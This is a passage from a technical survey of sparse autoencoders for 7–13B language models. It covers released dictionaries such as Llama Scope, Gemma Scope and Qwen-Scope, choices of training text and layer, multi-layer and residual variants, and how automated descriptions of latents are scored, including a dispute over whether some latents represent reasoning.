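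An individual can manage a single small training run. A model card from July 2026, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, describes a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. It was trained on only about 100 million tokens and explains about 80% of the variance. Whether that is enough training depends on how the latents will be used, because reconstruction can become good well before the latents become reproducible.

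### The released dictionaries

Most researchers can start from a released SAE. Besides Llama Scope, the two Gemma Scope releases and Qwen-Scope, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a set for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Goodfire released an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025). The table covers only residual-stream SAEs for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. "Chat" marks an instruction-tuned model, and the others are base models, which have only been pretrained.

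| Release | Model | Layers | Width | L0 | Variant | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32 | 32,768; 131,072 | 50 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 16,384; 131,072 | several per width | JumpReLU | Google's pretraining text |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B chat | 9, 20, 31 | 16,384; 131,072 | several per width | JumpReLU | the same text between chat markers |
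| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 12B, base and chat | all | 16,384; 262,144 | 10; 100 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka loss | pretraining text; for chat, the model's own replies |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 12B, base and chat | 12, 24, 31, 41 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 10; 50; 150 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka loss | as above |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B | all 36 | 65,536 | 50; 100 | TopK | Qwen's pretraining text |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-9B | all 32 | 65,536 | 50; 100 | TopK | Qwen's pretraining text |
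| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-8B chat | 0–8 | 65,536 | 160 | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B chat | 19 | not stated | 91 | based on Anthropic's L1 recipe | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

Gemma Scope also has wider dictionaries for a few layers of the base model. Layer 20 has one at every power of two up to 1,048,576 latents, and layers 9 and 31 also have one at that maximum width. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs that started from different random weights, for one combination of width and L0 on each of the four selected layers. These are useful for testing whether latents recur across training runs.

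The Qwen3-Instruct release covers only the first nine of the 8B model's 36 layers (layers 0 to 8), so it includes none of the middle or late layers that most studies use. The experiment by He, Wang and colleagues on making models refuse requests used layers 18 and 19 of the 1.7B and 4B models. They trained the 8B SAEs on 9 billion tokens but haven't yet published a full evaluation of them.

Most of the L0 values in the table are at or below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found evidence in smaller models that such values may be too low.

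The table omits reconstruction scores because the teams calculate them differently. Gemma Scope divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, while Llama Scope divides it by the squared length of the activation, which gives a higher score. An explained variance of 0.75 in Llama Scope may therefore mean a worse reconstruction than 0.75 in Gemma Scope.

### Pretraining text or chat logs

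Pretraining text is the default because it is plentiful and covers most of what a model has learned, but an SAE best fits the kinds of text that are common in its training data. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much their SAEs raised the language model's loss on different parts of the Pile, a public text collection. The increase was smallest on formulaic mathematics exercises and largest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspected that the Europarl result was due to their training text being mostly English.

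SAEs trained on short passages can still work fairly well on longer documents. Llama Scope used passages of 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many chats or documents. When its layer 15 SAEs were tested on documents of 8,192 tokens, reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

Goodfire argues for training on chat logs when the goal is to understand or steer a chat model. For its first Llama 3 SAE, it compared several kinds of text and chose LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with language models. SAEs trained on web text, or on a model without chat training, had interesting latents but worked less well in chat applications. According to Goodfire, this is because many features that affect a chat model's behaviour, such as one for answering in a certain style, are active on the special tokens that mark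 the turns of a conversation, which web text doesn't contain.

When Goodfire mixed chats with web text and other instruction data, it got more varied latents, but far more of them were dead or very rare, and the latents seemed less suitable for steering. This is probably because a mixture gives each feature fewer examples when the total amount of text stays the same. For example, a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens of chat, and never in other text, occurs 5,000 times in 500 million tokens of chat but only 1,250 times if chat makes up a quarter of those tokens. Goodfire expected mixtures to do better with more training. Its comparison is useful but not a controlled result, because it rests partly on the team's impressions and Goodfire published no scores for the different kinds of text.

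Chat logs also contain material that a company may not want to release. Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE before publishing it. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), it removed about 30% of the latents, including dead ones, and most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. The SAE may therefore lack latents needed to study how the model handles harmful requests, and their contribution to the activation will end up in the error term.

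### From a base model to its chat version

Most of the SAEs in the table were trained on base models, but most of the behaviour that people want to explain, such as refusing a request, occurs in chat models. Training a separate SAE for every chat version would take a lot of compute, so it would help if the base model's SAE also worked on its chat versions.

Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses and used both kinds of SAE to reconstruct its activations on them. The base SAEs raised the next-token loss by a small amount, only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.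 Missing these new features would raise a base SAE's FVU but hardly affect the loss.

Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat SAEs in this comparison on the same pretraining documents as before, placed between the markers for a user's turn and a model's turn, rather than on real chats. An SAE trained on real conversations might have done better and widened the gap to the base SAEs.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. He, Shu and colleagues applied the base model's SAEs to the chat version, using 4,000 conversations from WildChat, another collection of real chats. Only the last layer's SAEs did clearly worse than on the base model. At layer 15, the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the chat model. The researchers note that predictions on the chat text may be less sensitive to errors, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that the SAE suits the chat model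 better. They also had no SAE trained on the chat model for comparison.

Next-token loss can be a strange measure for chat models. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from some of Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs lowered its loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that chat training trains a model to write good answers, but not to keep predicting users' questions well. The reconstructions may then move the chat model back towards the base model, which does predict such text.

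These results are consistent with Goodfire's worse experience if the features that matter for chat behaviour are active at only a few positions. For example, if turn markers make up 1% of the tokens and the reconstruction error there is twice as large as elsewhere, they raise the average error by only 1%. So a base SAE is a reasonable choice for studying what a chat model represents in ordinary text. For behaviour that depends on the chat format, researchers should first measure the SAE's error separately at the turn markers.

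McDougall and colleagues combine the two approaches by starting each chat SAE from the finished base SAE and continuing to train it on conversations. The prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, and the Gemma 3 model itself generates the responses. Starting from the base SAE makes training faster and lets researchers compare the two SAEs' latents directly.

### Text that the model writes itself

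*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs only on text that the model generates itself. The model is given just the start-of-text token and samples the rest from its own next-token probabilities. The reasoning is that outside text may include material the model handles poorly, and the SAE would then learn from activations that don't reflect what the model can do.

The experiment compares pairs of TopK SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, with some pairs trained on the generated text and others on different datasets. For each pair, it measures how many latents the two SAEs share, how well they reconstruct the activations and how much they change the model's loss. A larger share of common latents would show that the generated text leads to a more repeatable dictionary, but not that the dictionary covers everything the model can represent, because a model can process many kinds of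 text that it would rarely produce unprompted. This is a particular concern for chat models, whose important behaviour is mostly a response to what a user has written. Gemma Scope 2 avoids this problem by using replies to real prompts.

### Narrow or wide

Llama Scope and Gemma Scope both found that, at the same L0, a wider dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately. The compute and memory it needs grow in proportion to its width. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so each of its SAEs with 1,048,576 latents has about 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as the language model itself.

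Wide dictionaries also need more text because each latent fires less often. With an L0 of 50, the average latent fires once in 328 tokens if there are 16,384 latents, but only once in about 21,000 tokens if there are 1,048,576. Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrow SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion, so the average latent in the widest dictionary would still have had only a sixteenth as many examples to learn from. Some of the extra latents may also represent common combinations of features that a smaller dictionary already covers, rather than new features.

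The best width depends on the use. Goodfire found that dictionaries narrower and sparser than usual work better for steering, and it expects broader ones to work better for classification. It reports no measurements for different widths, and its steering scores came largely from a language model acting as judge. In one example, Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate about the Andromeda Galaxy, and the judge kept giving high marks even when every factual claim in the answer was wrong. A researcher who wants to steer a model without damaging its answers would do better to test two or three widths from the same release. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both offer several widths, so this requires no new training.

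## Which layer to train on

Most SAEs describe the residual stream at a single depth, so anyone who trains or downloads one has to choose a layer. Because models have different numbers of layers, depth is easier to compare as a percentage than as a layer number. Layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B are both at 50%. Below, "middle" means 40–60% depth and "late" means 60–90%. These percentages are slightly imprecise because some teams number the first layer 0 and others number it 1, a difference of about 3 percentage points in a 32-layer model. Llama Scope's layer 15, for example, is the sixteenth layer.

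### What researchers choose, and why

Published work on models of this size tends to use layers at half depth or later. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE latents to generate more varied training data, uses a layer halfway through Llama 3.1 8B. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), which predicts how well training in one domain will transfer to others, uses much later layers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses Goodfire's SAE to detect unusual inputs.

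| Model | Layer | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 16 of 32 | 50% | *Less is Enough* |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 19 of 32 | 59% | Goodfire; Suresh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 67% | *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 31 of 42 | 74% | *SAE as a Crystal Ball* |
| Llama 3 8B chat | 25 of 32 | 78% | *SAE as a Crystal Ball* |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 25 of 28 | 89% | *SAE as a Crystal Ball* |

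Other studies have used layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (47%) and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B (50%). For larger models, He and colleagues report that Anthropic chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

Many of these choices follow convention. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B because earlier work did. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses layer 13 of the same model as its 50% depth point. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) put their single-layer SAEs at three-quarters depth and call this standard practice. Availability also matters, since Goodfire's release for Llama 3.1 8B contains only layer 19. Suresh and colleagues recommend using held-out data to choose a layer, but for Llama they used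 the only one available and noted that it fits broader evidence for middle-to-late layers.

Two other papers compared layers for their own tasks. *Less is Enough* trained SAEs at three depths, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) looked for the layer where a simple classifier worked best. Six papers are too few to estimate how common such comparisons are, but they show that "standard practice" can mean either 50% or 75% depth.

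### The argument for middle-to-late layers

The usual argument is that early layers mostly represent the current token, the last layers mostly represent the next token, and abstract properties such as topic or tone are easiest to read in the middle layers.

The claim about early layers holds mainly at the very start of the model, so it is a reason to avoid the first few layers but not the whole first half. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched released SAEs for latents that fire on just one word and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these latents were in layer 0. The Gemma models had no such concentration, and in Gemma 2 9B only 0.01% of the latents in layer 0 were of this kind. In Gemma 2 2B, about 83% of the latents in layer 0 had no close counterpart in layer 1, but the figure fell below 5% in later layers.

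Reconstruction scores give no reason to prefer the middle layers either. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error against L0 for evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 9B, and the curves changed smoothly with depth. In *Less is Enough*, an SAE at 25% depth in Llama 3.1 8B ended with a higher loss than SAEs at 50% and 75%, but raw losses at different layers aren't directly comparable.

Latents start to shift towards predicting the next word well before the last layers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted latents in Gemma 3 4B tied to the upcoming noun. There were few in the first half of the model. The count reached about 1,500 at layer 17 of 34, rose to 3,500 by layer 24 (71% of the way through the model), and then levelled off. Cho and colleagues found a similarly gradual change when they removed single-word latents from Gemma 2 2B. Removing one lowered its word's score by an average of 0.02 in the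 first quarter of the model and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early removals did more to disrupt later layers. The direct effect on the output also grew with depth in Gemma 2 9B.

A layer at 75% depth may therefore already hold a lot of information about the next word. The final layer was the only one where Llama Scope's base-model SAEs did clearly worse on the chat model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dominant direction that can distort SAE scores, and this direction also fades in the final layer.

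The best-known evidence that abstract properties are easiest to read from the middle layers is *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025), which used each layer's activations as a summary of a text for tasks such as classification. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This is limited support for training SAEs on middle layers, because the tasks used whole activations instead of SAE latents and much of the analysis uses models with about 400 million parameters. Beating the final layer also doesn't show that a layer at 50% depth is better than one at 75%.

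*Qwen-Scope* tests the choice of layer more directly on Qwen3-8B. At every layer, the team picked up to ten latents that fired more often on toxic passages than on clean ones, then labelled a new passage toxic if any of them fired. The best layer scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Only a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers scored high. When the team repeated the search in 13 languages, the toxic latents for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a related finding that correlations between languages in multilingual models grow until about three-quarters depth and then decline. *Less is Enough* reports a 3.46% advantage for the layer at 50% depth over the layer at 75% depth for toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B.

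Other results don't fit as well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a model to write descriptions of latents and tested it at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. Its scores dipped at 50% depth. At 70% and 90%, the descriptions again predicted well what makes a latent fire, but they described its effect on the output less and less accurately. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an exploratory blog post, tested four layers of Gemma 2 9B and found that SAE activations for texts on the same topic clustered together only at the last of the four. The set of texts was small, and a whole activation pattern can fail to cluster by topic even if a few latents track the topic well.

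A latent that responds to more than single tokens doesn't necessarily represent an abstract concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B that were more active on reasoning text. Inserting the tokens most associated with a latent into other text strongly activated it in at most 2% of cases. But the paper found that none of 40 context-dependent latents represented reasoning. Most tracked things like formal sentence structure or the vocabulary of a field.

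For 7–13B models, there is good reason to avoid the first few layers and the last one. Between about 40% and 80% of the model's depth, the best layer seems to depend on the property being studied, and layers have been compared thoroughly only for toxicity.

### Finding a latent is not finding where the model computed it

A latent for French at layer 16 shows that information about French is present there, but an earlier layer may have written it, because the SAE receives only the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of every layer up to that point.

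The total can be taken apart, however. For latent j with encoder direction Eⱼ, the dot product with the activation x splits exactly into one term for the token's original vector and one for each block so far:

Eⱼ · x = Eⱼ · (token vector) + Σ Eⱼ · (attention outputs) + Σ Eⱼ · (MLP outputs)

Suppose this comes to 3 for the French latent, with 2 from the MLP in layer 5, 1 from the attention block in layer 12 and nothing from the rest. Most of the signal then entered the stream at layer 5, although the SAE is on layer 16. This breakdown identifies only the blocks that wrote the signal. The attention block in layer 12 may have copied its share from an earlier token, where another block computed it.

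Another approach is to train SAEs on each block's output instead of on the stream, as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope also did. Their results conflict. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more than block-output SAEs did. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because all later layers read the stream, while a single block contributes only a small part of it. In Llama Scope, residual-stream SAEs generally did better, including on the increase in loss. He and colleagues suspect that the model spreads some features over several blocks, so each block's output contains only a fragment. If so, a block-output SAE gives more information about where a feature comes from but may miss part of it.

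### One dictionary for all layers

An SAE trained on one layer can't simply be reused on another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, unchanged, to nearby layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.14 at layer 8 to 0.30 at layer 7 and 0.25 at layer 9. At layer 10 it was 1.38, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. One latent that fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on at least 84% at layer 10. Each layer is a larger share of the depth of this 12-layer model than of an 8B model, so neighbouring layers in the larger model are probably more alike.

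In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on all layers. They treated the activation from each layer as a separate training example, so 500 million tokens run through Llama 3.1 8B would give 16 billion examples. Training takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer. Because all layers share the same latents, researchers can follow a latent through the model without first matching dictionaries from different layers.

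Lawson and colleagues found that individual latents fired at many different layers over 10 million tokens, but that on any one token, a latent was usually active at only one layer. For a single token, the variance in the layer at which a latent fired was only about 1–10% of its variance across all tokens. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward. They conclude that the model's representations drift from layer to layer, which makes it hard to match a single latent to a variable that persists across layers.

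Multi-layer SAEs reconstructed activations well on the small Pythia models, with an FVU of about 0.1, but less well on newer models. At an L0 of 32, FVU was 0.21 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 on Llama 3.2 3B, the largest model in the evaluation. Replacing Gemma's activations with their reconstructions raised its loss by 1.48, which multiplies perplexity by 4.4. On this evidence, a multi-layer SAE is a tool for studying how representations change with depth, but would be a risky replacement for a good single-layer SAE on an 8B model.

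Another design uses one SAE but picks the layer separately for each token. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small router to make this choice, together with the SAE that reconstructs the chosen activation. When Zeng and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3.2 1B, the router sent 99.4% of tokens to the same layer. Their own method uses gradients to estimate which layer's activation matters most for predicting the next token, then picks that layer. It found 5,319 interpretable latents, compared with 2,916 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

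Their reconstructions even lowered the model's loss, by 0.20 at an L0 of 64, but they also moved its predictions much further from the original than the TopK SAE's reconstructions did. An SAE is supposed to describe the model as it is, so the lower loss isn't necessarily an advantage for interpretability.

### Training only on what is new at a layer

Separate SAEs on several layers may learn the same information again and again as the stream carries it forward. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this repetition before training:

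1. Choose several layers, such as 2, 10, 18 and 26 in Gemma 2 9B.
2. For each neighbouring pair, fit a linear prediction of the later activation from the earlier one: h₁₀ ≈ A h₂ + c.
3. Train the later SAE only on the remainder, r₁₀ = h₁₀ − (A h₂ + c).
4. To reconstruct the full activation at layer 10, add the SAE's output to the prediction made from the reconstruction at layer 2.

If the model represents that a text is French at layer 2 and carries this forward unchanged, the linear prediction of layer 10 from layer 2 already includes it, so learning another French latent would do little to reduce the layer 10 SAE's loss. A latent in the later SAE is therefore evidence of something that changed between the two layers. The separation isn't perfect, because a block can compute something new that a linear map happens to predict.

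The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 160 on Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of layers. When they replaced all the chosen layers at once, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, while ReSAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. ReSAEs were also better at detecting labelled concepts with a single latent, averaging 84.0% accuracy against 78.6% for ordinary SAEs.

The loss comparison probably makes ReSAE look better than it is. Each reconstruction builds on the one before, so the seventh layer's reconstruction in the largest set can draw on 7 × 160 = 1,120 active latents, while an ordinary SAE has 160. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less of the variance, did worse in joint replacement at low k, and were usually worse at removing an unwanted attribute without damaging other information. Poduval and colleagues say that their results don't settle which layers to choose.

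### Choosing a layer for a given behaviour

Since no depth is best for everything, the choice should come from a comparison on the behaviour itself. A reasonable procedure for a 7–13B model is:

1. **Collect examples** with and without the behaviour, as similar as possible in subject and format, and set some aside for testing.
2. **Score every layer.** If released SAEs cover all layers, find the latent at each layer with the largest gap between how often it fires on the two kinds of example. A latent that fires on 85% of toxic passages and 5% of clean ones has a gap of 0.80. If there are no SAEs yet, train a linear classifier on the raw activations of each layer instead.
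3. **Shortlist two or three layers** that score well and are several layers apart. Leave out the first few layers and the last one unless the behaviour clearly depends on them.
4. **Train or download SAEs** for the shortlist with the same width and L0, and compare how well they detect the behaviour in the examples set aside.
5. **Test interventions separately** if the aim is to change the behaviour, because the layer where a latent detects it best may not be the best place to steer.

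The firing gap in step 2 comes from *Qwen-Scope*. For toxicity, choosing a layer by this gap usually gave the best layer or one very close to it, in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and across all four languages shown. The method needs enough examples, because with 200 of each kind and 65,536 latents, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.2 if many latents fire on half the examples. A linear classifier has a different weakness, since it can combine thousands of coordinates and succeed at a layer where no single latent captures the behaviour.

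If several layers score about equally but none scores well, the Qwen team suggests taking the best latent from each of a few top-ranked layers and flagging a passage when any of these latents fires. This helped most in languages where a single layer did poorly.

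## Whether a latent fits its description

An SAE on one layer of an 8B model has tens of thousands of unlabeled latents. Researchers usually have a language model write a description of each one, then test how well the description predicts where the latent fires. This checks only whether the description fits the latent. A latent can pass even if no other training run would find it, and latents can also score well when the SAE was trained on a model with random weights.

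### Writing a description and scoring it

The method is called automated interpretation, and OpenAI researchers first used it in 2023 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each latent fires.
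2. For each latent, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires. Mark the tokens it fires on and list how strongly.
3. Show the excerpts to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description to a scorer, also a language model, with 100 other excerpts in which the latent fires and 100 in which it doesn't.

The text chosen in step 1 affects which latents get a description. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,072 latents, 15% never fired on this sample, but only 1% never fired on a sample of the Pile.

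The scorer can do one of three tasks in step 4:

- In **detection**, it decides whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt.
- In **fuzzing**, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens.
- In **simulation**, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation with the true values.

Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Even so, scoring 100,000 latents by detection costs about $590, while writing their descriptions costs about $20. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5 on both of the cheaper tasks. Paulo and colleagues report these median scores:

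| What the descriptions were for | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SAE on Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 latents | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAE on Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 latents | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

SAE latents are clearly easier to describe than neurons. The difference in scores between the two models is harder to interpret, because the team tested the Llama SAE on the dataset used to train it. Small differences between SAEs may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two single runs of a benchmark version of this score must differ by about 0.016 to be distinguishable.

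A better description writer would probably not raise the scores much. When people described 100 of the latents, their descriptions had median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.75 for fuzzing, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B's. The remaining errors must come mostly from latents that have no good short description, or from the scorer.

Detection and fuzzing can give the same description very different scores. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B was described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted it. But it scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly every passage contains such a verb and the description doesn't specify which ones activate the latent. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a description identifies the right tokens but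 not the right contexts.

### Why the strongest firings flatter a latent

The easiest way to label a latent is to look at the passages where it fires most strongly, but these are often more alike than the passages where it fires weakly. One Gemma latent fired most strongly on "buffer", in the sense of something that separates or protects. Its weaker firings included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A description based on only the strongest passages covered just that sense of "buffer" and scored 0.74 on detection. A description based on the full range of firings included the other words and scored 0.93.

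Those scores came from a test that used equal numbers of excerpts from each tenth of the latent's range of strengths. Testing only the strongest firings would have hidden the problem. For example, if a description fits all of a latent's strongest 100 firings but only half of the other 900, a test on the strongest 100 would give a coverage of 100%, when the true figure is 55%.

Each weak firing matters less than a strong one, but there are many more weak firings, so together they can make up most of a latent's total activation. If the strongest 100 firings average 10 and the other 900 average 2, the weaker ones account for 1,800 of the 2,800 units.

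The choice of examples made a modest difference on average. Descriptions written from the strongest firings had a median detection score of 0.72, against 0.74 for those written from the whole range of firing strengths. They made it easier to rule out passages where the latent did not fire, but harder to recognise passages where it fired weakly.

Descriptions written from passages across the whole activation range can also be worse than those written from only the strongest passages. For a latent about food and leftovers, the whole range produced a vague description about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54 on detection, while the strongest passages produced one that scored 0.89. Trying both methods therefore makes sense, as long as both descriptions are tested on passages from the whole range.

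### Why a balanced score overstates the fit

Detection tests usually contain equal numbers of passages where the latent fires and where it doesn't. Firings are rare in ordinary text, so a description can score well on these tests even if the latent doesn't fire on most of the ordinary passages that fit the description.

Suppose that a description lets a scorer catch 90% of a latent's firings, with false alarms on 5% of the tokens where the latent is silent. On a balanced test, its accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. But if the latent fires on one token in a thousand, a million tokens of ordinary text would give these results:

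| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts a firing | 900 | 49,950 |
| Scorer predicts silence | 100 | 949,050 |

The scorer picks out 50,850 tokens that seem to fit the latent's description, but the latent fires on only 900 of them, or about 1.8%.

The average latent in Llama Scope's wider dictionary fires even less often, about once in 2,600 tokens, which would lower the share of the scorer's positive predictions that are correct to 0.7%. The problem is smaller when scoring whole passages, because a latent is more likely to fire somewhere in a passage than on a single token. If 3.2% of 32-token passages contain a firing, about 37% of positive predictions would be correct at the same error rates.

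For half of the chosen tokens to be real firings, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. A test with 100 examples where the latent doesn't fire can't measure such a low rate. Even if the true rate were 1%, the test would have a 37% chance of finding no false alarms.

Randomly choosing the passages where the latent does not fire also makes the test too easy. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only when it means the side of a river, but its description is just "the word bank". Few random passages mention any kind of bank, so the description could score very well even though it wrongly predicts that the latent fires on "bank" in the financial sense. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder examples from passages where similar latents fire.

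A balanced score is still useful for comparing two descriptions of the same latent or for discarding bad ones. Anyone who uses a description to predict where a latent fires should also report the share of positive predictions that are correct at the latent's natural firing rate.

### The dispute over reasoning features

It is easy to check whether a token is an apostrophe, but much harder to check whether a passage involves reasoning. Written reasoning has a distinctive vocabulary and style, so a latent that responds to these could be mistaken for one that represents the reasoning itself.

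In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19, using a mix of chats and reasoning text.

To find candidates, they chose ten words that are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in reference solutions to the same problems. They then gave each latent a score:

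ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × evenness^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

Each share is the latent's average activation divided by the total for all latents. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. Evenness is 1 if the latent responds equally around all ten words and 0 if it responds around only one, so a latent for a single word can't score above zero.

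The team inspected the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then strengthened each one and measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and eight reduced it by up to four points.

The largest gain from a single latent was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems solved. Galichin and colleagues conclude that strengthening such latents prolongs the model's reasoning and is associated with better results. But the latent behind the AIME gain slightly shortened the reasoning on all three of their benchmarks. The gains on MATH-500 are also partly due to selection, because they chose the best latents using that same benchmark.

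The other evidence is that an SAE trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B, before reasoning training, had no close match for any of the 46 latents. Adapting that SAE to both the reasoning model and its reasoning text produced matches for 51% to 60% of them. This links the latents to reasoning training, but that training also teaches the model a new writing style, which the latents may reflect instead.

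*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests the alternative explanation on the same SAE and on SAEs for other models, including Gemma 3 12B. For each SAE and dataset, it takes the 100 latents whose activation differs most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. It then inserts a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each latent into the web text and measures whether the latent becomes more active.

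Across the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the insertions. This range includes small effects and uses the insertion method that worked best for each latent. In the SAE from Galichin's team, 77% of the latents responded to insertions based on mathematical reasoning, and 46% responded strongly. With more general reasoning text, the figures were 59% and 25%.

Latents that didn't respond went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected, then tried to write text without reasoning that strongly activated the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but barely activated it. It had up to ten attempts and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested met the paper's criteria for a reasoning feature, including 40 tests on the SAE from Galichin's team. Many responded to phrases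 such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The paper also includes a theory of why this might happen. As shown earlier, an L1 penalty lowers every latent's value by λ/2 and sets any smaller value to zero. Suppose that λ/2 is 0.25 and that reasoning text contains a word cue of strength 1 along one direction, while the reasoning itself has a total strength of 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with a strength of 0.1 along each. The penalty lowers the cue's value to 0.75 and removes the reasoning entirely. This explains how an SAE could miss reasoning if the model spreads it over many directions, but it doesn't show that models do so.

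These results don't directly refute the claims about the 46 latents. The paper chose its candidates by a different method, so they may not include any of the 46. A few counterexamples show that a latent can fail to match its description, but not how often this happens in ordinary text. A latent for expressed uncertainty is also supposed to respond when someone inserts a word like "perhaps", even if the surrounding text contains no reasoning.

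The published version of Galichin and colleagues' paper contains no reply to these tests. On the evidence so far, "language of doubt and reconsideration" is a safer description of their latents than "reasoning". Strengthening such a latent could still change how the model solves problems, because the words a model writes affect what it writes next. A fairer test would apply word insertion and paraphrasing to the 46 latents themselves and measure error rates on ordinary text.

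### Descriptions based on effects

Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6. When they strengthened it, the model produced words related to reputation.

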